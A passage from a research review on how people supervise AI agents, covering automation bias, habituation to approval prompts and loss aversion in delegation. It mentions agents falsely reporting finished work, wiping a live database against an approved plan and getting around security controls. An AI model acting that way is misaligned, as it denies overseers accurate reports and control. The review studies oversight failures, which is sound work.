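Students also became more cautious after a loss, even though they thought another loss was less likely. Over the whole game, they gambled in 56% of rounds that followed a loss and 77% of the others. Yet they put the chance of another loss at 18% immediately after one, compared with 28% at other times, in line with the gambler's fallacy. So a supervisor's estimate of how likely an agent is to fail may be a poor guide to whether the supervisor is checking its work.

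Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, reproduced the result in three experiments but think people are less inconsistent than they seem. Their participants were looking for patterns in when the rare event occurred. Only 23% gave estimates that didn't depend on how recently it had happened. The rest tended to think it unlikely just after it had happened and increasingly likely as time passed. Among participants who also made choices, 83% tended to gamble less when they estimated a higher risk.

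A made-up case shows how this could produce both of Barron and Yechiam's results. Suppose a player puts the chance of a loss at 10% in four rounds out of five, and at 95% in the fifth because a loss seems due. Gambling makes sense at any estimate below 15%, so the player gambles in 80% of rounds, even though their average estimate is 27%. They are wrong to think they can predict the losses, but every choice follows from what they believe at the time.

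Participants in these experiments remembered the number of rare events fairly accurately. When Szollosi and colleagues asked at the end how many had occurred, the average answers were about 15, and the true number was 18. Participants' estimates for the next round were also more accurate when they were paid for accuracy. A supervisor might therefore answer "How often has this agent failed so far?" more accurately than "How likely is it to fail next time?"

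An AI agent's failures may cluster, so expecting patterns is also more sensible with an agent than with these gambles, whose odds never changed. A supervisor would be wrong to feel safe just after a failure because the next one isn't "due" yet.

### Failures that agent users have lived through

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, suggest that the description-experience gap also affects people who use AI agents. From Reddit posts, they listed 23 kinds of failure, such as ignoring an instruction, reporting work that the agent hadn't done, or continuing without making progress. Each of 73 users then considered five kinds. For each kind, users read a definition and a short scenario, said whether they had experienced such a failure, and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it was to notice and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards.

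Of the 365 ratings, 187 were of failures the participant had experienced, 114 of failures they could imagine in their own work, and 64 of failures they thought wouldn't happen there. People rated the failures they could imagine as 0.60 points more serious than those they had experienced, and were 0.87 points less willing to delegate after them. The differences were larger still for failures they thought wouldn't happen. The analysis allowed for some people being more lenient than others and some kinds of failure being worse.

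It couldn't allow for differences between failures of the same kind, which the survey questions made likely. Participants with experience rated their own most recent episode. Everyone else read a scenario and then rated the failure "if it happened to you". In one scenario, an agent departs from an approved plan and wipes an entire live database. Someone whose agent had only edited the wrong file would call their own episode mild, but could still agree that losing the database was a disaster. If most failures of any kind are mild, most people's latest one will be mild too, which could explain the difference in seriousness without any bias.

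Self-selection could account for much of the difference in willingness to delegate. Mittal and colleagues recruited experienced users, whose average rating of how often they used agents was near the top of a five-point scale. People who had given up on agents after a bad failure were unlikely to take part. Suppose 100 people suffer the same failure, after which 30 stop using agents and would rate their willingness to delegate at 1, while 70 carry on and would rate it at 4. The average for all 100 is 3.1, but a survey of current users would give an average of 4.0. This 0.9 difference is as large as the one in the study.

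Participants also rated failures they had experienced as 0.48 points easier to notice than failures they could only imagine. One would expect this difference even if experience had taught them nothing, because people can report only the failures they noticed.

Even if the differences are real, they don't fit the usual explanation of the description-experience gap. In the button experiment, the people who took too much risk were mostly those who had seen too few losses, but in the survey the less worried people had seen the failure. Respondents also said how bad a failure was, whereas the gap concerns how much weight people give to its probability. A simpler explanation is that people who have dealt with a failure know how to recover from it. Those with experience were more likely to propose changing the agent's instructions or checking its work by hand, while those without it were more likely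 to propose restricting what the agent could do.

The study shows that supervisors can't rely on experience to learn about the worst failures. Participants tended to consider the more serious kinds harder to notice. Only one of the 14 people who rated the exposure of private information had experienced it, and only 5 of 17 had seen an agent get around a security control, so most people will know about such failures only from reading about them.

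Memory is also not a random sample of experience, although the formula for *k* remembered tasks assumes it is. Before showing participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them to describe something that had gone wrong. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example of the kind of failure under study. Nobody mentioned an agent flattering them or apologising too much, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated this failure had experienced it. How often participants recalled a kind of failure unprompted was unrelated to how many had experienced it.

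### When people do learn

People can learn an AI's reliability well under the right conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds with an AI that reported how confident it was. In each round, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour the AI picked as the most numerous, and judged whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time in every condition, but its confidence was roughly appropriate in one, too high in another, too low in another and reversed in another, meaning it was right more often when it was less confident.

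| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements in rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly appropriate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

To explain how people learned, Li and Steyvers used a model in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* that it is right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

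Here *b* is a person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much attention they pay to its confidence. After each round, the model adjusts both in proportion to the difference between *v* and what happened. With the average values for the overconfident AI, someone who saw 60% confidence would at first have thought the AI about 70% likely to be right, but by the last round only about 32% likely. Participants had learned to distrust moderate confidence while still trusting very high confidence, which is more useful than trusting the AI less overall.

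Many people didn't learn how to use the reversed AI. With it, 44% of participants were still right in at most 12 of the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions. That 44% had largely stopped using the AI's confidence as a clue but hadn't worked out that they should read it backwards. Like the people in Hirata and colleagues' shape experiment, they may have struggled because they didn't expect that kind of connection.

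Participants had unusually good feedback. Immediately after every round, they found out whether the AI was right, whether or not they had believed it. The rule linking confidence to accuracy never changed, and the clue was so informative that a perfect learner could have been right 97% of the time. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all. A supervisor who finds out whether the AI was right only when they check its work or follow its advice has much less to learn from.

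Failures were also common. An AI that is wrong half the time fails about 25 times in 50 rounds. A supervisor whose agent fails on 2% of tasks would need about 1,250 tasks to see 25 failures if they noticed every one, and about 2,080 if they checked every task but caught only 60% of the failures.

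## Checking less as an AI keeps succeeding

A supervisor whose agent rarely fails finds nothing wrong in most checks. After a few hundred tasks without a failure, they may well check less closely, and this isn't clearly a mistake. Psychologists were studying this problem in pilots long before AI agents existed, and they distinguish automation bias from complacency.

Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, traces the distinction between two kinds of resulting error to work by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a manager pays an invoice twice because an AI agent gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice, as when a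 manager refuses to pay a genuine invoice because the agent called it a fake.

Definitions of complacency vary, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds general agreement that complacent people monitor an automated system less often than some standard requires, and that they miss failures as a result. So before we call a supervisor complacent for checking less, we have to say how often they should have checked.

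### Experiments in the cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Eighty students took part, half of them with the computer (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000), and those without it performed better.

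A report titled *Automation* compares how people responded to the same events with and without an aid. It attributes the omission errors (missed events that the aid didn't flag) to having the aid, because a general tendency to complacency would have affected both groups. But the aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, so whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. Suppose people notice 90% of problems unaided, 95% of those the aid flags and 60% of those it misses. The aid then does more good than harm if it flags at least 86% of problems.

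However, in 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh linked complacency to consistently reliable automation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of aircraft with computerised displays through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who *felt* accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots both feel more accountable and check more. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing expected cues that had never appeared, so a person can sincerely report a check that didn't happen.

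These experiments establish that automation can cause errors people wouldn't make alone, but they had no comparison group with a fallible human assistant.

### Accepting an AI's wrong answers

Wrong suggestions from an AI can badly mislead even experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions improved accuracy. The study also cannot show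 that the initial run of correct suggestions made the radiologists less careful, because all of them saw it.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) varied whether an AI's first suggestions were correct. In the experiment, 2,784 participants looked at ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants said whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves. The first three were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the others, and four of the remaining seven were wrong for everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, cites this experiment.

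The AI's performance on the first three tables made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. Three tables may be too few to make people check less, but with a sample this large, the result counts against the idea that a few early successes are enough.

Extra work had a clearer effect. Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. They accepted more wrong figures, which Beck and colleagues attribute to a cognitive shortcut. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%).

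People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics and were less accurate. The sceptics' advantage may depend on how often the AI was wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of wrong figures but also rejects 30% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 65% and rejects 20%. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic judges 76% of them all correctly and the enthusiast 71%. If only 2% are wrong, the sceptic judges 70% correctly and the enthusiast 80%.

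Participants probably missed many of the errors for reasons that had little to do with the AI. They caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't help. Since nobody did the task without AI suggestions, the experiment can't show how many mistakes people would have made on their own.

### When the agent's code looks fine

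In both experiments the AI gave advice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) instead studied people supervising a coding agent that edited files directly. Their 36 participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each completed two rounds of three short tasks. Participants had to run a set of automatic checks before handing in their work, and the instructions made clear that these checks covered only basic functionality. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct in one task, had a silent defect that the checks missed in another, and had a visible defect in the third, where the code failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem.

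In one task, the agent added up gym members' charges but ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the mistake, because the total should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed it.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), excluding one attempt that had no usable result. After 34 of the 43 failed attempts (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

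Few of them had skipped checking altogether:

| How far participants got | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the two remaining defects in other ways. In 23 tasks, they had only rerun an existing example, asked the agent to "check" its code or made a similarly general check. In five, they misread evidence that was on the screen. So the main problem was poorly chosen checks, which a supervisor could keep running indefinitely without suspecting anything.

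Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. Some of the extra time went into fixing the defects they had found, so it isn't clear that working more slowly improved detection. Skill made a clearer difference, with beginners resolving 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

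Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though their confidence hardly changed. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but the checks they ran were more often the right ones. One participant said failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped participants improve.

### What a visible failure did for the next task

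Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that failure briefly restores people's scrutiny and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

Only 12 people contributed to the first figure and six to the second, and a test that compares people rather than tasks gives *p* = .046. The researchers call the finding suggestive. Participants resolved 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in one about merging class times, so a chance difference in the mix of tasks could also produce a large gap. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average success rate, but each average came from 11 or 12 attempts, including some of those being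 compared.

The published figures allow a closer look. They fit together only if participants resolved 13 of the 24 defects, not 12, which makes little difference. They also suggest that the tasks in each set always came in the same order. If so, the results for four of the six tasks break down as follows:

| What came just before the silent defect | Equipment and waitlist tasks | Billing and attendance tasks |
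|---|---|---|
| A visible failure | 8 of 12 resolved | 5 of 12 resolved |
| A correct task | 1 of 11 resolved | 7 of 12 resolved |

On the equipment and waitlist tasks, participants who had just seen a correct task did much worse than those who had just seen a visible failure. Difficulty can't explain the gap because the tasks were the same. On the billing and attendance tasks, participants who had just seen a correct task did slightly better. Overall, participants resolved 13 of 24 defects after a visible failure and 8 of 23 after a correct task, a difference that chance could easily produce. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that one success makes people check less carefully.

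### Trusting the AI and trusting one's own check

A supervisor can be too confident in an agent's work for two quite different reasons. They may think the agent fails less often than it does, or they may think they would have noticed if it had failed. If they never reject good work, the chance that approved work is wrong is

*P*(wrong | approved) = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*),

where *p* is the agent's failure rate and *c* is the share of failures that the supervisor's check catches.

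Suppose an agent fails on 30% of tasks and a check catches 40% of the failures. About 20% of approved work is then wrong. A supervisor who knows the failure rate but thinks their check catches 90% of failures will estimate 4%. A second supervisor, who knows the check's limits but thinks the agent fails on only 5% of tasks, will estimate 3%. Both are far too confident, but only the second trusts the AI too much. Telling the first about the agent's mistakes would not change their estimate, because they already expect those mistakes.

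The confidence ratings in *Looks Fine to Me* mix these two beliefs, because participants rated the finished code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating people's confidence in their own judgement. In that study, 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a function's result breaks a stated rule. They judged whether each assertion was correct and rated their confidence. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

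The programmers accepted half of the faulty assertions and were as confident in those judgments as in the rest. Explanations in plain English didn't improve their accuracy overall. Poor explanations made them less accurate than good ones did, but more confident than having no explanation did (4.25 compared with 3.99). The programmers may judge assertions written by people just as badly, but the experiment didn't test this.

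### When checking less makes sense

Checking a reliable AI less often can be reasonable rather than complacent, because checking takes time and finds less when failures are rare. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a person should stop a multi-step agent to confirm its work. In a 16-step image-editing task, the best policy was to check nearly every step if the agent got each step right 70% of the time or less, and to check only once, at the end, if it did so 99% of the time. An agent that is 99% accurate per step completes all 16 without error 85% of the time, while one at 70% almost never does.

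Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular AI users, who described much the same reasoning. These users checked important work closely and accepted unimportant work with little scrutiny. One said that after seeing an AI do a good job, they would become "mindless" and let it get on with the task.

This reply holds even if a supervisor misses most failures and so thinks the agent is better than it is, because missed failures don't distort the decision whether to keep running the same check. In the earlier rule, the failure rate times the catch rate is how often checks find something, so the supervisor doesn't need to know how many failures it misses. With a $5,000 loss and a $40 check, checking pays if it finds a failure more than once in 125 tasks.

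Supervisors do need to know what share of failures their checks catch to decide whether to use the agent at all. Suppose checks find a failure in 1% of tasks. If they catch 60% of failures, the ones they miss cost an average of $33 per task. If they catch only 39%, as in the coding experiment, the missed failures cost $78 per task. The checks look equally useful in both cases because they find the same number of failures.

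Checking less is hardest to defend once checking has stopped altogether, because the supervisor then learns nothing more about silent failures, and the agent may get worse after an update or move on to harder work. If its failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, a supervisor who checks every tenth task and catches 60% of the failures in those tasks will find the first one after about 333 tasks, on average. A supervisor who never checks may not learn of a failure until a customer complains. People who underweight rare events are especially likely to stop checking too soon.

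The reply also doesn't excuse the misses in the coding experiment, where a third of the agent's first attempts were silently wrong and most participants did check. Some participants said the stakes felt low, and they were right, because failures had no consequences for them. With failures that common and stakes that low, the experiment can't show how closely people should watch a reliable agent at work.

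### What experienced users do

Records of real use show how supervision changes with experience, though they rarely show whether the work was any good. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the share of Claude Code sessions in which users automatically approved every action rose from the 20% mentioned earlier for new users to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

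Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent, while experienced users let it work and step in when it needs redirecting. This is plausible, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, and that the product requires approval by default until users change the setting. The Decoder interprets the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

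Interruptions are also a poor measure of error detection. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. If experienced users' turns last longer, those users will also interrupt more per turn even if they interrupt no more per hour.

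Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment on whether people notice a bad action when asked to approve it. While 1,053 paid testers did coding work, the experimenters replaced one of each tester's permission requests with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated alternative to manual approval, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose.

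The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, but it could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click. About 83% approved the command even early on, so most of the problem was there before repetition had much chance to cause it.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a careful person would approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they still exercise judgement. They may be saving it for decisions where it makes more difference.

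*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth, approval rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

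Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, because reviewers who were only updating their trust would have inspected the code as closely as before. But better code also needs fewer comments, and reviewers usually have less to say about code they approve. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality and that the agents received updates during the period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a steady rise in approvals, but not the decline in the language of reviews expected from habituation.

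### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a stronger claim than that people check less. Agents produce more plans, tool calls and explanations than anyone can follow, and ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. People who no longer do the work themselves also lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation that they would need to intervene. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators become less prepared for a failure as the system becomes more capable.

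Mitchell and colleagues' most distinctive argument is about training. Developers may train agents on users' approvals, treating them as a sign that the agent did well. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, this training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next supervisor's judgement worse. They present this loop as a possibility and cite no case in which anyone has measured all of it.

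They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's figures on interruptions are some evidence for adaptation, but only if the interruptions come at the right moments. The coding experiment shows that people can easily be active without checking what matters.

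The same experiment also doesn't support the view that supervising AI erodes people's skills. Participants with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at resolving silent defects, and the group as a whole did better after one round of feedback. With 36 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of experience, and an hour or two in a laboratory can't show whether skills fade over years. To detect that, researchers would have to plant errors in the work that the same supervisors check over many months, and compare those supervisors with similar people who still do the work by hand.

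## Fear of losses and the wish to stay in control

Supervisors can also err by keeping too much of the work. Some won't delegate a task to an AI that would do it better, and others delegate it but insist on approving every step. They may give possible losses too much weight or like to decide for themselves.

### A delegation choice in prospect theory

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of saving a company $100 on a task and a 5% chance of costing it $1,000. Delegating the task would save the company $45 on average (0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $1,000), but a supervisor might still refuse.

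Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, could explain the refusal in two ways. In this theory, people judge a result as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually their current position. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the value of a gain or loss *x* as

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses.

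The 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient, which means that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. The power of 0.88 makes each further dollar matter slightly less than the one before. The theory also replaces each probability *p* with a weight,

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*c* / (*p*^*c* + (1 − *p*)^*c*)^(1/*c*),

where *c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a loss then counts as 11%, and a 95% chance of a gain as only 79%.

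| How the supervisor counts | Value of delegating |
|---|---|
| Plain expected value | +$45 |
| Losses count 2.25 times, everything else linear | −$17.50 |
| Probabilities weighted, everything else linear | −$32 |
| All the 1992 estimates together | As bad as losing about $45 for certain |

Overweighting a small chance of loss is enough to make a supervisor refuse, even without loss aversion, so a refusal alone doesn't reveal its cause. The weights also come from people who were given the odds in writing. A supervisor who learns the odds by using the agent may instead underweight rare failures, as the button-pressing experiments suggest. If they treat the risk as 2%, delegating is worth $98 − 2.25 × $20 = $53 to them, and they will accept despite being loss averse.

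Loss aversion can even favour keeping the agent once a company is used to it. If the budget already assumes the $100 saving, the supervisor will see giving up the agent as a $100 loss, which counts as −$225. Keeping the agent means a 5% chance of falling $1,100 short of the budget, which counts as −$123.75. A supervisor who would refuse to adopt the agent would therefore also refuse to give it up if it were already in use.

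Refusing also makes less sense when there are many such tasks. A loss-averse supervisor who considers 100 of them one at a time will refuse them all. Together they would earn $4,500 on average, with only about a 3% chance of an overall loss if failures are independent.

### How common loss aversion is

The 2.25 is the median for 25 graduate students, who received the same payment whatever they chose. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The delegation example breaks even at 1.9. Delegating would be worth +$4 to a supervisor at the lower end of that range and −$10 to one at the upper end, so a supervisor with average loss aversion would be nearly indifferent.

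Averages may also hide large differences between people. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, surveyed 3,000 people representative of the US population and found that about half were loss *tolerant*, meaning they gave losses less weight than gains. In one sample of 1,000, 60% accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. The Americans surveyed didn't simply enjoy gambling, since only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90.

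Chapman and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed loss tolerance because they mostly studied students and often didn't offer gambles that lose money on average. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, and young graduates in the survey resembled the students. Professionals who supervise AI may therefore be more loss averse than the general public.

Loss aversion also depends on the amounts at stake and how researchers present them. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion* lists five studies by Zeif and Yechiam (2022), with 2,001 people, that found no loss aversion for small amounts when gains and losses appeared symmetrically. Collins, in *The case against loss aversion*, quotes the marketing researcher David Gal, who denies that a general loss aversion bias exists. The pooled average makes his claim hard to accept for typical laboratory choices, but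 it would be rash to assume that any particular supervisor is loss averse.

The evidence on probability weights has similar strengths and weaknesses. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and confirmed that people respond too weakly to differences in probability. But the estimates depended heavily on how researchers asked the questions, which shouldn't matter if the weights reflect stable preferences.

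### Choosing the worse expert when more is at stake

If an algorithm reduces the chance of a loss, loss aversion should make people keener to use it. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 students in Germany. Half earned €5 in a tedious coding task, received it in cash, and then risked losing €3 of it on an investment. They could leave the decision to an algorithm, with a 30% chance of loss, or to a human expert, with a 40% chance. The other half earned €2 and could gain €3, with a 70% chance with the algorithm and 60% with the expert. Everyone finished with either €5 or €2, and the odds were the same in both groups.

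Most students chose the algorithm over a less reliable expert, but 23% of those facing a loss chose the expert, compared with 9% of those hoping for a gain (*p* = .007). Bizer and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Prospect theory can't explain the result, because a 30% chance of losing €3 is better than a 40% chance however much someone hates losing. The researchers suggest that a loss feels more serious than a missed gain, and that people avoid algorithms more when the consequences seem serious.

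Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, varied the consequences directly. They asked 150 students to imagine choosing between a management consultant who succeeds in 60% of cases and a computer program that succeeds in 70% as an adviser to a company. The share who chose the consultant was 17% when the decision hardly mattered to the company and 31% when failure could threaten its existence (*p* = .056).

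Filiz and colleagues put more weight on the 99 business students, among whom the share rose from 12% to 36% (*p* = .008). Subtracting these students from the totals shows that the share fell among the other 51, from 30% (7 of 23) to 21% (6 of 28). These groups are too small to show that the other students behaved differently, but the decline is a reason not to rely on the stronger result.

The stakes were also imaginary, because every student earned €1 for a success whatever happened to the company. The two experiments ran in the same laboratory during the same two weeks of 2024, so they may have shared participants. Neither experiment included a choice between a better and a worse human adviser. People under threat may choose worse in general, in which case the results are weak evidence about algorithms in particular. Bizer and colleagues cite a conflicting study by Lin and colleagues (2023),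 in which the difference between gains and losses affected trust in a human's recommendations but not in a computer's.

If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, it will be expensive. A 10-percentage-point advantage in the success rate is worth 10 cents when success pays €1, and €100,000 when it pays €1 million. A real manager could reasonably suspect that the program's failures would be worse than the consultant's, but the students had no reason to think so.

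### When nobody knows the odds

The students knew how often each adviser succeeded, but supervisors often don't. People tend to dislike unknown odds even when these are no worse on average, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg observed that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with an unknown mix. If there is no reason to think the unknown mix favours either colour, the chance of winning is the same with both urns.

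Suppose a bookkeeper makes mistakes on 5% of invoices, and a new agent makes them on either 1% or 9%, with equal probability. For a single invoice the two are equally risky, so a supervisor who would pay extra for the bookkeeper is ambiguity averse. With many invoices, the agent is the better choice if the supervisor can measure its mistakes and switch back. The supervisor would keep a 1% agent and replace a 9% one with the bookkeeper, so over time the expected error rate approaches 3%.

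However, if the agent will process 1,000 invoices before anyone checks them, the supervisor should expect either about 10 mistakes or about 90, compared with about 50 from the bookkeeper. A company that can cope with 50 mistakes but not 90 has a good reason to choose the bookkeeper. Disliking unknown odds is more reasonable when an AI works at a scale or speed that leaves the supervisor no time to learn from its first mistakes.

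People don't apply this caution evenly. Tversky and Kahneman note that people often prefer a bet in a field they know well to a matched bet on pure chance, although the odds in the familiar field are vaguer. Similarly, an accountant might reject an agent because its error rate is unknown, even if they have never measured their own.

### Regret

A supervisor may also refuse to delegate because they expect to regret it. People feel regret when a different choice would have turned out better, and disappointment when the outcome would have been better with more luck. In 1982, David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed regret theory, in which people give up some expected value to avoid regret.

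In Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, 212 people imagined making three decisions that turned out badly, such as when to buy airline tickets. The advice came from either an AI or a human expert. Half the participants read that they had followed it and it was wrong, and the rest that they had rejected it and it was right. Average regret was close to 4 out of 5 in every group:

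| | AI's advice | Expert's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, and it was wrong | 4.10 | 3.96 |
| Rejected, and it was right | 3.93 | 4.07 |

Neither difference between the AI and the expert was statistically significant. The overall pattern was only just significant (*p* = .049), and answers to the two questions that made up the regret score were not very consistent with each other. Participants were more willing to use the expert again than the AI, but mistakes did not clearly reduce willingness to reuse the AI more than willingness to reuse the expert. The study is therefore weak evidence that people feel more regret when an AI is involved.

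Following bad advice and rejecting good advice also produced similar regret, but real supervisors rarely learn about both mistakes. If they delegate and the agent fails, they see the failure and may regret delegating, as most of the students in *Assistant or Actor?* did. If they do the task themselves, they usually never find out that the agent would have done it better. They can therefore avoid regret by refusing to delegate, and fear of blame may make refusing more tempting.

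### Choosing for oneself

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people who had picked their own lottery ticket asked about four times as much to sell it as people who had been handed one. Langer called this an illusion of control, because picking a ticket doesn't make it more likely to win. Critics reply that people may only overestimate how well they can predict the winner. A supervisor who feels safe because they approved an agent's action could be making either mistake.

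People may also value choosing for its own sake. Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot reported in 2017 that people gave up money to make their own choices instead of delegating them. Overconfidence didn't explain this, because the researchers accounted for how well participants said they expected to do. Participants also seemed to know they were giving up money. When the money is their own, this is arguably a preference and not a mistake. The same preference is harder to defend when a supervisor acts on it and an employer or a patient bears the loss.

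Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, compared the appeal of control with that of profit. In their first experiment, 211 people in the UK imagined choosing between an algorithm and a human expert to invest part of their income. Each adviser promised a return of either 3% or 21%, and either gave the participant the final say or invested automatically. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

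A higher return from the algorithm moved the average answer 2.4 points towards it, while having the final say moved it only 0.5 points. The effect of control looks small partly because the difference in returns was very large. If preferences change in proportion to the return, having the final say was worth nearly 4 percentage points of return, which is a lot when stock markets return about 10% on average. The choices were hypothetical and the conversion is rough, but participants evidently cared about the final say.

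Participants also cared about having the final say when the adviser was a human expert, where it moved the average answer by 0.67 points. The wish for control seems to persist with AI, but there is no sign that it gets stronger. Wanting the final say was also rational in this experiment, because participants lost nothing by having it and could always accept the adviser's choice.

### Letting a drone fly too long

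People who keep control don't necessarily use it cautiously. Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020), in *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, had 105 students supervise a simulated drone that flew itself and photographed traffic at ten junctions. The students decided only how many rounds, up to eight, it should fly at each junction.

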